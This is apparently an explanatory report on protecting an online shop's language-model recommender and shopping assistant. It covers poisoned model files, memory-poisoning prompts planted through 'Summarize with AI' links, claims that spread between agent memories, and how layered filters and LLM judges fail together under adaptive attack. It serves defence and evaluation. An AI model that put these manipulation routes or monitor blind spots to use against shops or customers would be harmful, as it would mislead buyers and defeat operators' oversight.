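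The list helps detect problems only if someone compares it with reports of new ones. Its completeness also depends on what suppliers disclose. If the maker of the base model won't name the model's training data, the shop has to leave that part of the entry blank.

### Opening files safely and restricting tools

Some model files can run code when a program opens them. Files in Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an attacker can add other commands to them. The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening the file doesn't run commands from it, but the model can still contain a backdoor.

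Many older models need converting to the safer format, and the conversion itself can be attacked. OWASP mentions an actual attack, published by the security company HiddenLayer, that used a model merging or conversion service to put malware into a publicly available model. The shop can avoid such services by converting the file on its own isolated machine.

That machine should have no internet connection, customer data or stored passwords. Malicious code in a file will then have little to steal and nowhere to send it. Isolation is harder to maintain once a part is in use. LiteLLM, for example, needs keys to call model suppliers' services. The shop can give it separate keys with spending limits, so a theft does less damage and staff can cancel those keys without stopping everything else.

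Agent tools need similar limits. Under the principle of least privilege, each tool gets only the permissions it needs. The shop's search tool has to fetch web pages, but it doesn't need to read delivery addresses, write to the assistant's memory or place an order. As with payment approval, software outside the model should enforce these limits. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and would extend its guidance towards enforcing controls while an agent is running.

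A tool can do harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, the shop allows its search tool to fetch text, but that text might falsely claim that a certain kettle won a noise test, so the shop still has to filter it. The shop should also pin the tool's description, which affects whether the model uses the tool, and have a person approve any change. Otherwise a supplier could replace a harmless description with a manipulative one after approval.

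### When a hosted model changes

Pinning by hash doesn't work for a hosted model, because the shop never has the file. The supplier can change the model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it without changing the model's name. The shop should ask for a dated version that won't change without notice, and repeat its release tests whenever it moves to a new one.

A shop that ranks products with a hosted model should also test it between announced changes. Suppose the shop sends the model 1,000 test requests every night, and one kettle appears in 20 of the resulting lists on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. If the requests are independent, a rise this large would happen by chance about four times in 1,000. That is rare enough to investigate if the shop tracks only the kettle, but if it tracks 1,000 similar products, it should expect about four such false alarms a night. It can repeat the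 test with new requests for the products that rose, and contact the supplier only if the rise persists.

Nightly tests should detect a general change in ranking, such as a new preference for well-known brands. Like the release tests, they may well miss a backdoor. They also cost money, which is a reason to keep the nightly set small and run the full release test only when there is a known change.

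A contract can cover some of what testing can't. The shop can ask the supplier to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available for a few months, report security incidents quickly and refrain from training on the shop's data. OWASP advises customers to keep checking the terms after they sign up. In one of its scenarios, a model operator changes its terms so that it can train on customers' application data unless they explicitly opt out. A contract doesn't prevent a compromise, though, and a small shop may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. With a free model from a public repository, there may be no supplier to hold responsible.

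### What is recommended and what the law requires

The 2026 edition of OWASP's voluntary guidance on the ten main risks for language-model applications, published in August, ranks supply-chain problems fourth, down from third. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the software company Superblocks, the recommended response is to check where models come from and vet third-party parts before deployment.

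The lower rank is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains that a community vote determines three-quarters of the ranking and incident data determines the rest. Supply chain moved down because excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. A shop whose agent uses tools should also read OWASP's separate list for agents.

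Legal duties depend on the country and on what the supplier does. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law requires a written contract with any company that processes customers' personal data on the shop's behalf, for example by running a hosted model on their purchase histories. The shop must also choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of data security.

Under the text adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials from December 2027. The Act applies to products that companies place on the market, so a recommender that runs only on a shop's own website is probably outside it, although some of the software the shop buys may be covered. The Act does not specifically require a shop to verify a model's signature or test it for backdoors. A regulator investigating a leak of customer data could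 still ask why the shop had skipped basic checks on its suppliers.

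## Watching and correcting the system in use

Every safeguard described so far lets some manipulation through. Once a manipulated item appears in recommendations, the harm depends on how soon the shop notices, how far the effect spreads and how much of it the shop can undo.

Operational safeguards also use information that doesn't exist before release, such as what the system recommends to real customers and which purchases they return. As with output checks, the shop doesn't need to know how an attack works to notice its result.

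The number of lists affected by manipulation grows in proportion to the time taken to stop it. If manipulation puts a kettle in 500 extra lists an hour, stopping it after two hours limits the total to 1,000, while a shop that checks once a day could reach 12,000. This calculation leaves out any notes planted in the assistant's persistent memory.

### Promotional instructions in "Summarize with AI" links

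Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) reports more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The researchers found them by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days.

The method needs one click on a "Summarize with AI" button on a website or in an email, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The most aggressive examples added whole marketing descriptions. The companies involved were all real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes adding such a button about as easy as installing a website plugin.

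These figures count attempts, so they are good evidence that ordinary companies will try this, but they don't show how well it works. Microsoft did not report how often an assistant stored the note, or whether a stored note changed a later recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also acknowledges that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot.

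Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, and to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete anything unfamiliar. Security teams can search emails, chat messages and click records for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Copilot filters prompts, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and control what it has stored.

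Another suggestion is to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The user can open the references, but the explanation is weaker evidence, because a model that treats a planted note as the user's own preference can give a sensible reason for following it.

### How a planted claim survives in memory

*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in recommenders that give every user and every item a language-model agent with a written memory. After each interaction, the system compares the user agent's choice with the real user's, and a language model rewrites both the user's and the item's memory. A claim in an item's memory can therefore enter the memory of the next user who interacts with that item. The rewriting makes the claim read like part of that user's own tastes, which Hao and colleagues call "reflection laundering".

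To measure how long a claim lasts, the researchers added one artificial user to a simulation of 100 users and the CDs and records those users had bought. Its memory contained four rare phrases. The researchers let this user take part in the first of five rounds, then removed it. Whenever one of the phrases appeared in another user's memory, they checked whether any of the four was still there in later rounds.

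| Rounds after the claim first appeared | Memories that still contained it | Average number of users per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 30 |
| 2 | 81.7% | 29 |
| 3 | 79.3% | 18 |
| 4 | 81.6% | 2 |

Without the artificial user, the phrases appeared at a rate of 2%. The system rewrites these memories every round, so the model has written any remaining phrase again. The last row adds little, because it covers only about two users in each of ten runs, but the other rows are consistent.

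The claim also reached users who shared no item with the artificial user. The share of users whose memories had contained at least one phrase rose from 2% after the first round to 38% after the fifth. On a separate measure, 34% of users who shared an item with the artificial user had a final memory that expressed the claim, as did 26% of those connected through one other user and 7% of those further away. In a control with the same interactions but no claim, this figure was zero for all three groups.

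The researchers put these phrases directly into a memory, which a seller can't do, so the experiment shows the effect of a claim once it is in memory but not how easily it could get there. Their attack, VirusCascade, uses only an ordinary merchant's access. It rewrites the item's description around the reasons people like popular products and adds five fake accounts per 100 genuine users. On two datasets, the promoted item reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users, compared with 19.9% for the best rival attack in each setting.

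Those lists ranked only 100 candidates. If the promoted item was always one of them, a random order would have put it in the top 20 for 20% of users and in the top ten for 10%. The attack put it in the top ten for about 12% of users on average. Hao and colleagues don't report the item's exposure without an attack, but most rival attacks left it far below 20%, so it probably ranked badly to begin with. The attack was much stronger on musical instruments, where the item reached the top ten for more than half of users.

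Nobody knows how this attack would work with two million customers. When the researchers kept the five fake accounts but increased the number of users from 100 to 500, average top-20 exposure fell to 12.4%. The effect also faded over 20 rounds when the attacker did nothing further, though it remained measurable. As in the title attacks on RecFormer, overall recommendation accuracy hardly changed.

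The risk fell for CDs when only users had memories and items kept fixed descriptions. Top-20 exposure dropped from between 37% and 55%, depending on the recommender, to between 15% and 28%. For films, exposure hardly changed.

Hao and colleagues also tested four existing defences, one at a time, on the CD data. The table gives the average top-20 exposure across three recommenders.

| Defence | What it checks | Exposure of the promoted item |
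|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46.1% |
| Fraudar | Patterns of account behaviour | 32.0% |
| A-MemGuard | Memories | 22.5% |
| ONION | Unexpected words in text | 22.0% |
| TrustRAG | Memories | 13.8% |

Each defence also changes how the recommender works, so comparisons between rows are approximate. TrustRAG's result suggests that it is worth controlling what enters memory and how the recommender uses it. But A-MemGuard also works on memory and did no better than ONION, a text filter, so protecting memory doesn't by itself make a defence effective.

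### Sources, delays and expiry dates

The first control is to record the source of each memory entry. The record should include where the information came from, when it arrived and which earlier entries the model used to write it. When the model rewrites an entry, the new version should keep the old sources, and the shop should trust it no more than the least reliable of them. Otherwise a seller's claim can end up stored as a customer's preference, with no record of how that happened.

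Microsoft's finding shows that a simple source label can mislead. A "Summarize with AI" link puts its prompt in the customer's own message box, so a system that labels the prompt "customer message" would give it the highest level of trust. The software should record separately whether the customer typed the text or a link supplied it.

The shop can also ask the customer to approve certain notes before it stores them. It should ask about notes that name a brand, a seller or a website, but not about her budget or the size of her flat. Delaying permanent storage is less intrusive. The assistant uses a new note during the current visit but stores it permanently only after a day, which gives the shop time to discover a bad source, but a customer who returns the same evening may have to repeat her budget.

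Expiry limits how many planted notes accumulate. If ten get through every day, the shop will have 3,650 after a year without expiry, but only about 300 at any time if notes expire after 30 days. The 30 days should start when the original information arrived, because a claim that gets a new date with every rewrite might never expire. In the *Virus Cascade* experiment, the model rewrote the planted claim in about four out of five cases each round. Hao and colleagues didn't test expiry, so its benefit in practice is unknown.

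### Watching exposure and releasing changes gradually

A shop that already caps each item's daily exposure has the counts it needs for monitoring. It can compare the number of lists that contain an item in a given hour with the number for the same hour in previous weeks. It should also count appearances by brand, because a planted note may favour everything a company sells.

Seller behaviour helps staff interpret a rise. They should look more closely at a rise, and review it before others, if the seller edited the description an hour earlier, made 50 small edits in a week, or received a burst of orders from new accounts. None of these proves manipulation.

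Staged release means trying a change on a few customers first. The shop tests a new model before release, then uses it for 1% of customers for a day. These 20,000 people receive about 20,000 lists. A kettle that normally appears in one list in a thousand should appear in about 20 of them, so 60 appearances would stand out.

The same method works for sellers' text. The shop can use a kettle's new description for 5% of requests and keep the old one for the rest. If the kettle appears three times as often with the new text, the text is the likely cause. But the kettle would also appear more often if an honest seller had added that it is quiet, so the comparison doesn't show whether the seller did anything wrong. Corrections to prices and safety warnings should skip the trial.

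### Quarantine and fewer connections between agents

Quarantine isolates a suspicious item, account or agent without deleting it. For example, a shop could keep a suspicious kettle out of its assistant's lists and prevent its description from creating new memories, while still letting customers find the kettle through ordinary search.

Hu and colleagues tested quarantine in the same film simulation as their privacy experiments. In the main experiments, an attacker controlled a quarter of the agents. The team adapted a defence called T-Guard, which can block a suspicious agent from all memory updates, suppress only some of its updates, or let it continue. The defence delayed the spread of planted content and lowered the final level of that content, whether each user agent handled one, two or three films per turn.

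A system can also limit connections before anything goes wrong. Fewer films per turn generally slowed the spread, but not always. In one attack, the final level was lower with one film per turn than with two, and about the same with two as with three. In another, user agents showed no consistent pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that extra connections spread harmful content but also bring honest interactions that help agents recover from it.

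Sparse connections can make detection less useful too. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing connections of agents that a trained detector labels as attackers. It reduced contamination among user agents in every setting, but gave item agents almost no protection when connections were sparsest.

Hu and colleagues didn't measure recommendation quality with the defences running, so a shop can't tell from these results how much accuracy it would lose. A modest version of these defences for the kettle shop would limit how many customers' memories one description can affect in a day. That would contain a bad description without cutting off everything else.

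### Rolling back the system and its training data

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the model, prompt, catalogue or memory. It requires saved copies, and staff should practise using them before an incident. If the shop records the source of each note in memory, it can delete only the notes that came from a bad description. Otherwise, it may have to restore the entire memory to an earlier time and lose every valid note added since then.

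The click log also needs correcting, because the next model will train on it. *EchoTrace* (2026), earlier titled *Echoes in the Loop*, simulated five cycles in which recommenders retrained on interactions that followed their own recommendations. The simulation had no attacker, and in the main experiments every new interaction came from a recommendation. *EchoTrace* treats this setup as a stress test rather than a realistic setting.

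The simulated recommenders did not correct their own errors. One used a language model to infer users' details from the films they had watched. The model inferred the wrong occupation for 93% of users, labelling many of them film critics, an occupation that wasn't in the data. The error rate was still above 93% in later cycles. The recommenders also favoured popular items more strongly in the last cycle than in the first.

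The evidence that errors persist is stronger than the evidence that they grow. For example, the share of film users whom the model labelled as male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. The exception was a recommender that ranks items with a language model, where the distance between two groups of users in the model's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none. *EchoTrace* doesn't establish how this would affect customers.

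After restoring the old description, staff at the kettle shop should also mark the clicks and orders that the manipulated listing attracted, and exclude them from training.

### Telling customers and sellers

The shop should tell customers if manipulation may have influenced something they bought, and tell the seller which text caused the problem and how to appeal. It should also report manipulative websites to the search services that list them, since a page removed from one shop's assistant is still available to other shops' assistants.

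Google's spam policies for web search count attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May and explains that it applies existing rules rather than adding new ones. Google uses automated detection and, when needed, human review. Under its policy on third-party content that exploits a host site's reputation, Google notifies affected sites and lets them request reconsideration. This is a reasonable model for the shop's own appeals.

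The policy covers only Google Search, so it does not apply to a note planted in another company's assistant. It describes what Google may do but includes no figures on how often Google catches this kind of manipulation.

### One incident in the kettle shop

Suppose a kettle normally appears in 100 lists an hour. At 09:00 its seller publishes a new description, and the number jumps to 600. The description also leads the assistant to store notes saying that customers want a feature only this brand advertises. The notes don't name the brand, so they don't need approval. This shop records the source of each note but has no one-day delay.

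| Time | What staff learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Nothing, because the input filter accepts the text | Nothing |
| 10:00 | The hourly count is 600 instead of 100 | The software alerts staff and stops storing notes based on the description |
| 10:30 | In 1,000 saved kettle requests, the item appears in 30 lists with the old text and 180 with the new | An analyst checks what the seller changed |
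| 11:00 | The new text is the likely cause | Staff restore the old text and quarantine the kettle |
| 12:00 | A search by source finds 120 notes from the description | Staff delete them, along with any notes the model derived from them |
| 14:00 | Customers placed 30 orders from the affected lists | Staff pause unsent parcels and exclude the clicks and orders from training |
| 16:00 | The remaining facts are clear enough to explain | Staff write to the 30 buyers and the seller |
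| 09:00 next day | A second reviewer agrees that the old text is acceptable | The kettle returns for 5% of customers, and later for everyone |

The kettle appeared in about 1,000 more lists than usual before the quarantine. With one check a day, it would have appeared in 12,000 more, and the assistant could have stored 2,880 notes instead of 120. The source records also prevented a much larger deletion. The assistant had handled about 250,000 requests between the seller's edit and noon, so restoring the entire memory to 09:00 would have deleted roughly 250,000 notes to remove 120.

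Some harm remains. Other kettle sellers lost sales that morning, and a few buyers may already have received something they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

### Late warnings and genuine sales surges

Monitoring reacts only after harm has begun. The shop often can't undo payments or leaks of personal data, so purchases still need approval beforehand, however good the monitoring is. Monitoring is more effective for memory. If a planted note would influence recommendations for a year, deleting it after two days cuts its active time by more than 99%.

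Slow growth can escape both an exposure cap and an hourly count, so the shop needs to compare today's figures with last month's as well as last week's. Small attacks may still go unnoticed amid ordinary variation.

Monitoring can also flag genuine demand as manipulation. Suppose a presenter praises the kettle on a television programme and demand rises sixfold in an evening. Staff can compare the kettle's rank under the old and new descriptions, because genuine demand should raise it with either text. Fake accounts can produce the same pattern, so staff also have to check whether the buyers are established customers and whether orders began to rise when the programme aired.

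These checks take time, so it makes sense for the shop to act in the meantime, starting with measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. Holding back new memory notes for a day does almost no harm to an honest seller. Removing the kettle from recommendations could cost the seller its best sales of the year, so the shop should wait for evidence that the rise isn't genuine, unless the listing could endanger or defraud customers.

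## Combining the layers: the case for it and whether they fail together

The strongest argument for layered safeguards is that each one uses different evidence. An input filter reads text. An output check compares the answer with the catalogue or with a second ranking, while a training defence can compare the histories of all customers at once. Supplier checks compare a file with the one its publisher released, and monitoring counts what appears in customers' lists. Neither a title filter nor pinning a software library can deal with both a seller who changes three words in a title and a library that steals passwords.

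Reviews of language-model security already match defences to stages in this way. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place data poisoning mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning, and prompt injection at deployment. They recommend data cleaning and provenance tracking for the early stages, robust training for the middle, and input filtering with output moderation at the end. Moia and colleagues also map each defence to a phase of development or operation.

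The table below applies the same idea to the kettle shop. A safeguard counts as prevention if it can stop the manipulation from influencing recommendations, as detection if it can flag some cases, and as recovery if it can limit or undo the damage. Memory has its own row because attackers can target it directly, as *Get the Agents Drunk* (2025) describes.

| Entry point | Input | Output | Development | Third-party parts | Daily operation |
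|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's title or description | Detection | Detection | Prevention | No effect | Recovery |
| Purchases by fake accounts | No effect | Recovery | Prevention | No effect | Recovery |
| Web page fetched during a request | Detection | Prevention | Prevention | No effect | Recovery |
| Note planted in memory | Detection | Detection | No effect | No effect | Prevention, recovery |
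| Poisoned public dataset | Detection | Recovery | Prevention | Recovery | Recovery |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | Detection | Recovery | Detection | Prevention | Recovery |
| Malicious software library | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevention | Recovery |

Each of the first four places does nothing at one or more entry points. Daily operation helps at every entry point, but mostly after harm has begun. A shop that put safeguards in only one place would therefore either leave a gap or rely on cleaning up afterwards.

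The table overstates the protection because it marks what a safeguard can do, not how often it succeeds. An input filter can detect a backdoor only if the trigger is in the text, as in the BadRec attack by Ning and colleagues, and even their scanner missed many single-word triggers. The table also shows that five safeguards rarely provide five chances to stop an attack. Four of them apply to a manipulated title, but a malicious library is subject to one check before it runs and one clean-up afterwards.

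### How miss rates combine

Suppose sellers manipulate 1,000 listings. The shop has a title filter and an independent ranker that uses purchases, and each misses 20% of the manipulated listings when tested alone. The filter lets 200 through. The number that get past both depends on the ranker's miss rate on those 200, which may be quite different from 20%.

| Share of the filter's misses that the ranker also misses | Listings that pass both | Combined miss rate |
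|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 40 | 4% |
| 80% | 160 | 16% |
| 100% | 200 | 20% |

For any number of layers, the combined miss rate is m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁₂ × …, where m₂|₁ is the share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 also misses, and m₃|₁₂ is the share of the misses common to layers 1 and 2 that layer 3 also misses. Darapaneni and colleagues instead multiply each layer's standalone miss rate, which gives the same answer only if the layers fail independently, as in the 4% row.

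Layered safeguards can do better than they would if they failed independently. If the ranker catches everything the filter misses, the combined miss rate is zero, even though each safeguard alone misses as much as before. Supporters of layering hope for this when they choose safeguards that use different evidence.

A second layer can't raise the miss rate if the shop acts when either layer flags a listing. If the shop acts only when both flag it, the second layer can raise the miss rate. Two independent detectors that each catch 80% would then catch 64% together and miss 36%. *SemanticShield* (2025), which detects fake accounts, uses a language model in its second stage to audit user histories and screen suspicious users further. If a second stage receives only the accounts that an earlier stage suspected, it can clear honest customers, but it can't catch a fake account that the earlier stage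 passed.

Layers can also fail together without any technical connection, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the manipulated titles are crude and both safeguards catch all of them. The other half are subtle, and each safeguard independently misses 40% of those. Each safeguard therefore misses 20% of all manipulated titles. But 16% of the subtle titles get past both, which is 8% of all manipulated titles and twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

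### What makes failures coincide

The most obvious cause is a shared model. If the shop uses the same language model to judge titles at upload and to review explanations before they reach the customer, a harmful phrase that passes the first check will probably pass the second. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation is also higher between more accurate models, so replacing both judges with better ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

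Safeguards can also share training examples. If staff train the title filter and the monitoring software on the same confirmed cases, neither has an example of a trick that nobody has yet caught. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), compared two detectors that read the same network at different depths and had the same training pool. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, the highest of any pair, but only 0.026 above the paper's null comparison. According to the paper, part of even the remaining association probably reflects differences between sets of harmless text. Shared training is therefore a plausible cause of joint failure, but a high correlation alone doesn't prove it.

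In a recommender, the most serious problem is probably that the layers rely on the same evidence. Retrieval grounding gives the model item records to base its answer on, but sellers write much of what is in those records, so it isn't a fully independent check. The small edits that Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia studied target both the retriever and the ranker. If both use the same edited description, grounding the answer in it doesn't help.

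RETURN, Ning and colleagues' method for repairing customer histories, relies on other customers' behaviour, which rewriting an item's title doesn't change. RETURN and a text filter would therefore have different weaknesses, at least until an attacker also creates fake accounts.

Finally, one layer may rely on another's decision. Suppose the input filter marks a listing as "approved" and the monitoring software raises its alarm threshold for approved listings. If the filter approves a listing it should have blocked, the monitoring software is then less likely to flag it. The shop can avoid this by withholding the filter's decision from the monitoring software and showing it only to the analyst who investigates an alarm.

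### Two judges or a judge and a rule

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures in safeguards for AI agents, testing whether a second check catches what the first one misses. The same question applies to recommenders, though the agents tested were not recommenders. The test used 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges, three of them from one vendor.

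| Pair | Missed alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| One judge and the pattern rules | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One judge missed 59 actions, and the other, which has a miss rate of about one in ten, missed about half of those (29). Of the roughly 75 actions that got past the rules, the judge missed seven, about its usual rate.

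Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln(P)/ln(g), where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The judge and the rules were equivalent to about 2.1 layers. Using judges from different vendors had no clear advantage.

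Adding more judges doesn't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that together the judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for equally correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives almost the same figure. It also implies that a hundred such judges would be worth about 4.6 independent ones, and that no number would be worth more than 4.8.

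A mixed committee can still be much better than a weak judge. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), replacing a single judge with a majority vote of seven different models reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. The single judge was Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable open model in the test, so some of the gain may come from adding stronger models rather than from voting.

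Yang also compared adding the rules to a panel of three judges with adding a fourth judge, counting the actions that the panel missed and the new member caught across all four possible panels. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. When a referral counted as a catch, the rules' lead shrank to 31 against 21. A shop should therefore decide how to count referrals before it compares safeguards, and it should count them as catches only if somebody reviews them.

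A safeguard's standalone score can be a poor guide to its value in a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. The number of attacks that got past the whole stack didn't change, because the judges had already caught nearly all the attacks that the new rules caught, and no panel of three had missed any of them.

These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested for this formally but had too little data, so the safer conclusion is that no dependence showed up. On a separate set of 87 actions, mostly outside the rules' intended area, the rules missed 53%, and the difference between the two kinds of pair was much less clear. Changing the technology doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model,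 built for making judgements, and found that the two tended to go wrong in the same places and that using one to back up the other gained little.

For the kettle shop, what a rule checks matters as much as its independence from the judge. Suppose the shop's judges had the same miss rates as the pair in the table, and the rule requires every recommended item to be in the catalogue. The rule would stop all invented items, whereas two judges would let 5.2% through. But a seller's real kettle with a manipulated title always passes the rule, so a judge plus the rule would miss 10.5% of such titles, twice as many as two judges, even though the rule's mistakes don't resemble the judge's. The shop needs a check that is both different from the judge and relevant to the attack, such as the ranker based on purchases.

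### RoLLMRec, a layered recommender

Results for pairs of checks don't show how a complete stack behaves. Maloyan reports that a multi-layer defence cut attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%, but this was for language models in general. For recommenders, the closest thing to a complete stack appears to be RoLLMRec, which Shehmir and Kashef (2026), in *RoLLMRec*, designed to resist prompt injection and fake accounts. It has four defensive modules:

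- A prompt shield looks for known phrases and unusual text, and runs a trained classifier. It usually rewrites a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it.
- Retrieval grounding adds information about items to the prompt so that the model has facts to work from.
- Trust-aware scoring takes the apparent trustworthiness of the material into account when ranking items.
- A feedback loop audits the recommendations for suspicious patterns and uses what it finds to update the system.

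The design also has a component for images and other media, but Shehmir and Kashef didn't test it. Their three datasets were MovieLens (about 6,000 users and 3,700 films), Amazon Books (53,000 users and 92,000 books) and Yelp (25,000 users and 31,000 businesses).

The abstract of *RoLLMRec* claims 15–25% higher resilience under a 10% prompt-injection attack. It names BERT4Rec, RecVAE and LightGCN for comparison, none of which has a defence against attacks. These systems also work from records of user behaviour and don't read written prompts, so it is unclear what prompt injection would mean for them. If the 15–25% is relative to these three, it is weak evidence that four layers are better than one good filter.

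The other main claim is a robust hit rate above 0.63. Hit rate at ten is the share of test cases in which the right item appears in the top ten, and the robust version measures this under attack. The figure means little without the hit rate on clean prompts. If the attack affects a tenth of prompts and the score is averaged over all prompts, a system with a clean hit rate of 0.70 could fail on every attacked prompt and still score 0.63.

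A hit rate also measures accuracy, not how widely an item is promoted. In the attack on RecFormer, a promoted item reached far more users while accuracy stayed the same. *RoLLMRec* also reports a "perturbation sensitivity index" below 0.135, which suggests that recommendations changed little under attack, but this too is an average. Its semantic stability score, above 0.60, concerns transfer to new kinds of data, not attacks.

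RoLLMRec covers three of the five places. The shield works on the input, trust scoring affects the output, auditing is part of daily operation, and grounding supports both input and output. The two places it leaves out matter most against backdoors. It doesn't check third-party models, datasets or tools, and although it retrains its own classifier, it doesn't separately protect the recommender's training data.

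### RoLLMRec against a wider set of attacks

The original injection test used five handwritten prompts, all of the same general type. In June 2026 the developers, Shehmir and Kashef, published a much harder test of their own system in *Automated adversarial red-teaming for evaluating robustness in LLM-based recommender systems*. They had GPT-4 write attacks in 16 categories over eight rounds, using the successful attacks to guide later ones. After each round they did what they call hardening, which meant retraining the shield's classifier on the successful attacks, adding those attacks to a database of known signatures and tightening the trust thresholds.

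| Data | Attacks | Success before hardening | Success after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 697 | 48.1% | 12.3% |
| Amazon Books | 648 | 42.4% | 18.5% |
| Yelp | 654 | 52.0% | 16.2% |

To their credit, Shehmir and Kashef published results that undermine their earlier claims, and they say that narrow tests had inflated those claims. The system was weak even against direct instructions to the recommender, a category the original test did cover. On Amazon Books, 43 of 44 such instructions got through before hardening. After hardening, about half still succeeded on the other two datasets.

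The improvement after hardening is probably smaller than it looks. The hardened system was tested on the same collection of attacks that had supplied its training examples, so the lower rates don't show how it would handle new ones. On Amazon Books, hardening also made attacks that use misleading examples in the prompt more successful, apparently because the classifier had adapted to more common types of attack.

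Chance may account for some of the recorded successes. An attack counted as successful if it got past the modules and the target item rose in the list by any amount. Even before hardening, only about two thirds of harmless prompts produced a top ten that shared at least five items with an earlier baseline list. If lists vary that much on their own, some targets will rise even when the attack has no effect.

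Most of these attacks were also in the requester's own prompt. A customer who manipulates her own request changes her own list, which does little for a seller. The closest equivalent to seller manipulation was text hidden in simulated reviews or item data, which made up only 17 of the 648 Amazon attacks. None of the 17 succeeded before hardening, which is a good result for RoLLMRec, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be well above 10%.

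### Removing one module at a time

The follow-up study has the most direct evidence on what the layers contribute together. Shehmir and Kashef ran the 648 Amazon attacks on the hardened system with all four modules, with each module removed in turn, and with no modules.

| Version of the system | Attack success | Increase over the full system |
|---|---|---|
| All four modules | 18.5% | – |
| Without the prompt shield | 49.8% | 31.3 points |
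| Without retrieval grounding | 27.3% | 8.8 points |
| Without trust scoring | 23.7% | 5.2 points |
| Without anomaly auditing | 21.4% | 2.9 points |
| No modules | 91.3% | 72.8 points |

The full stack beats its best-known part, since removing any one of the four modules made the system worse. The shield matters most by a wide margin, but the table has no row for the shield alone, so it doesn't show how much a shop would lose by relying only on that filter.

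The four separate increases add up to 48.2 points, but removing all the modules at once produces an increase of 72.8. Shehmir and Kashef conclude that the modules achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and that they cover different kinds of attack. But the gap suggests that their coverage at least partly overlaps. If two modules both catch an attack, it is still blocked when either one is removed, so it counts toward the combined increase but not toward any of the separate ones.

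Assuming that no module's output depends on the others, attacks caught by exactly one module account for 48.2 points, and those caught by two or more account for the remaining 24.6. So about two thirds of the stopped attacks were caught by a single module and had no backup. If the modules had caught completely different attacks, their separate increases would have added up to 72.8.

The breakdown by attack type better supports the claim that the modules specialise. Removing retrieval grounding raised the success rate of text hidden in reviews and item data from 0.8% to 78.9%. Removing trust scoring raised the success rate of prompts that assign the recommender a new role from 9.8% to 62.7%. One would expect results like these from layers that use different evidence.

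The percentages don't fit the number of attacks. With 17 hidden-text attacks, one success would be 5.9%, so a single run can't produce 0.8%. Shehmir and Kashef may have averaged several runs, but they report using a single random seed. An automatic classifier they applied afterwards placed only 27.7% of the published attacks in any of the 16 categories. The overall pattern is plausible, but somebody should repeat the test before a shop relies on the figures for individual attack types.

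Other studies of recommender safeguards provide less evidence about layering. GuardAgent's developers tested one detector by removing parts of it, and the *VENOMREC* and *Virus Cascade* experiments tested each defence separately. No published experiment appears to add or remove safeguards across all five places.

### Attackers who aim for the overlap

All these miss rates depend on which attacks the testers choose. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and adjusts to it, won't send a representative mixture. Yang notes that adaptive attacks have defeated published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the earlier example with crude and subtle titles, 8% of the mixture got past both safeguards. A seller who learned to write only subtle titles would get 16% past the same safeguards. Yang therefore warns against treating two checks whose failures are nearly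 independent as protection from an attacker who looks for cases that both miss.

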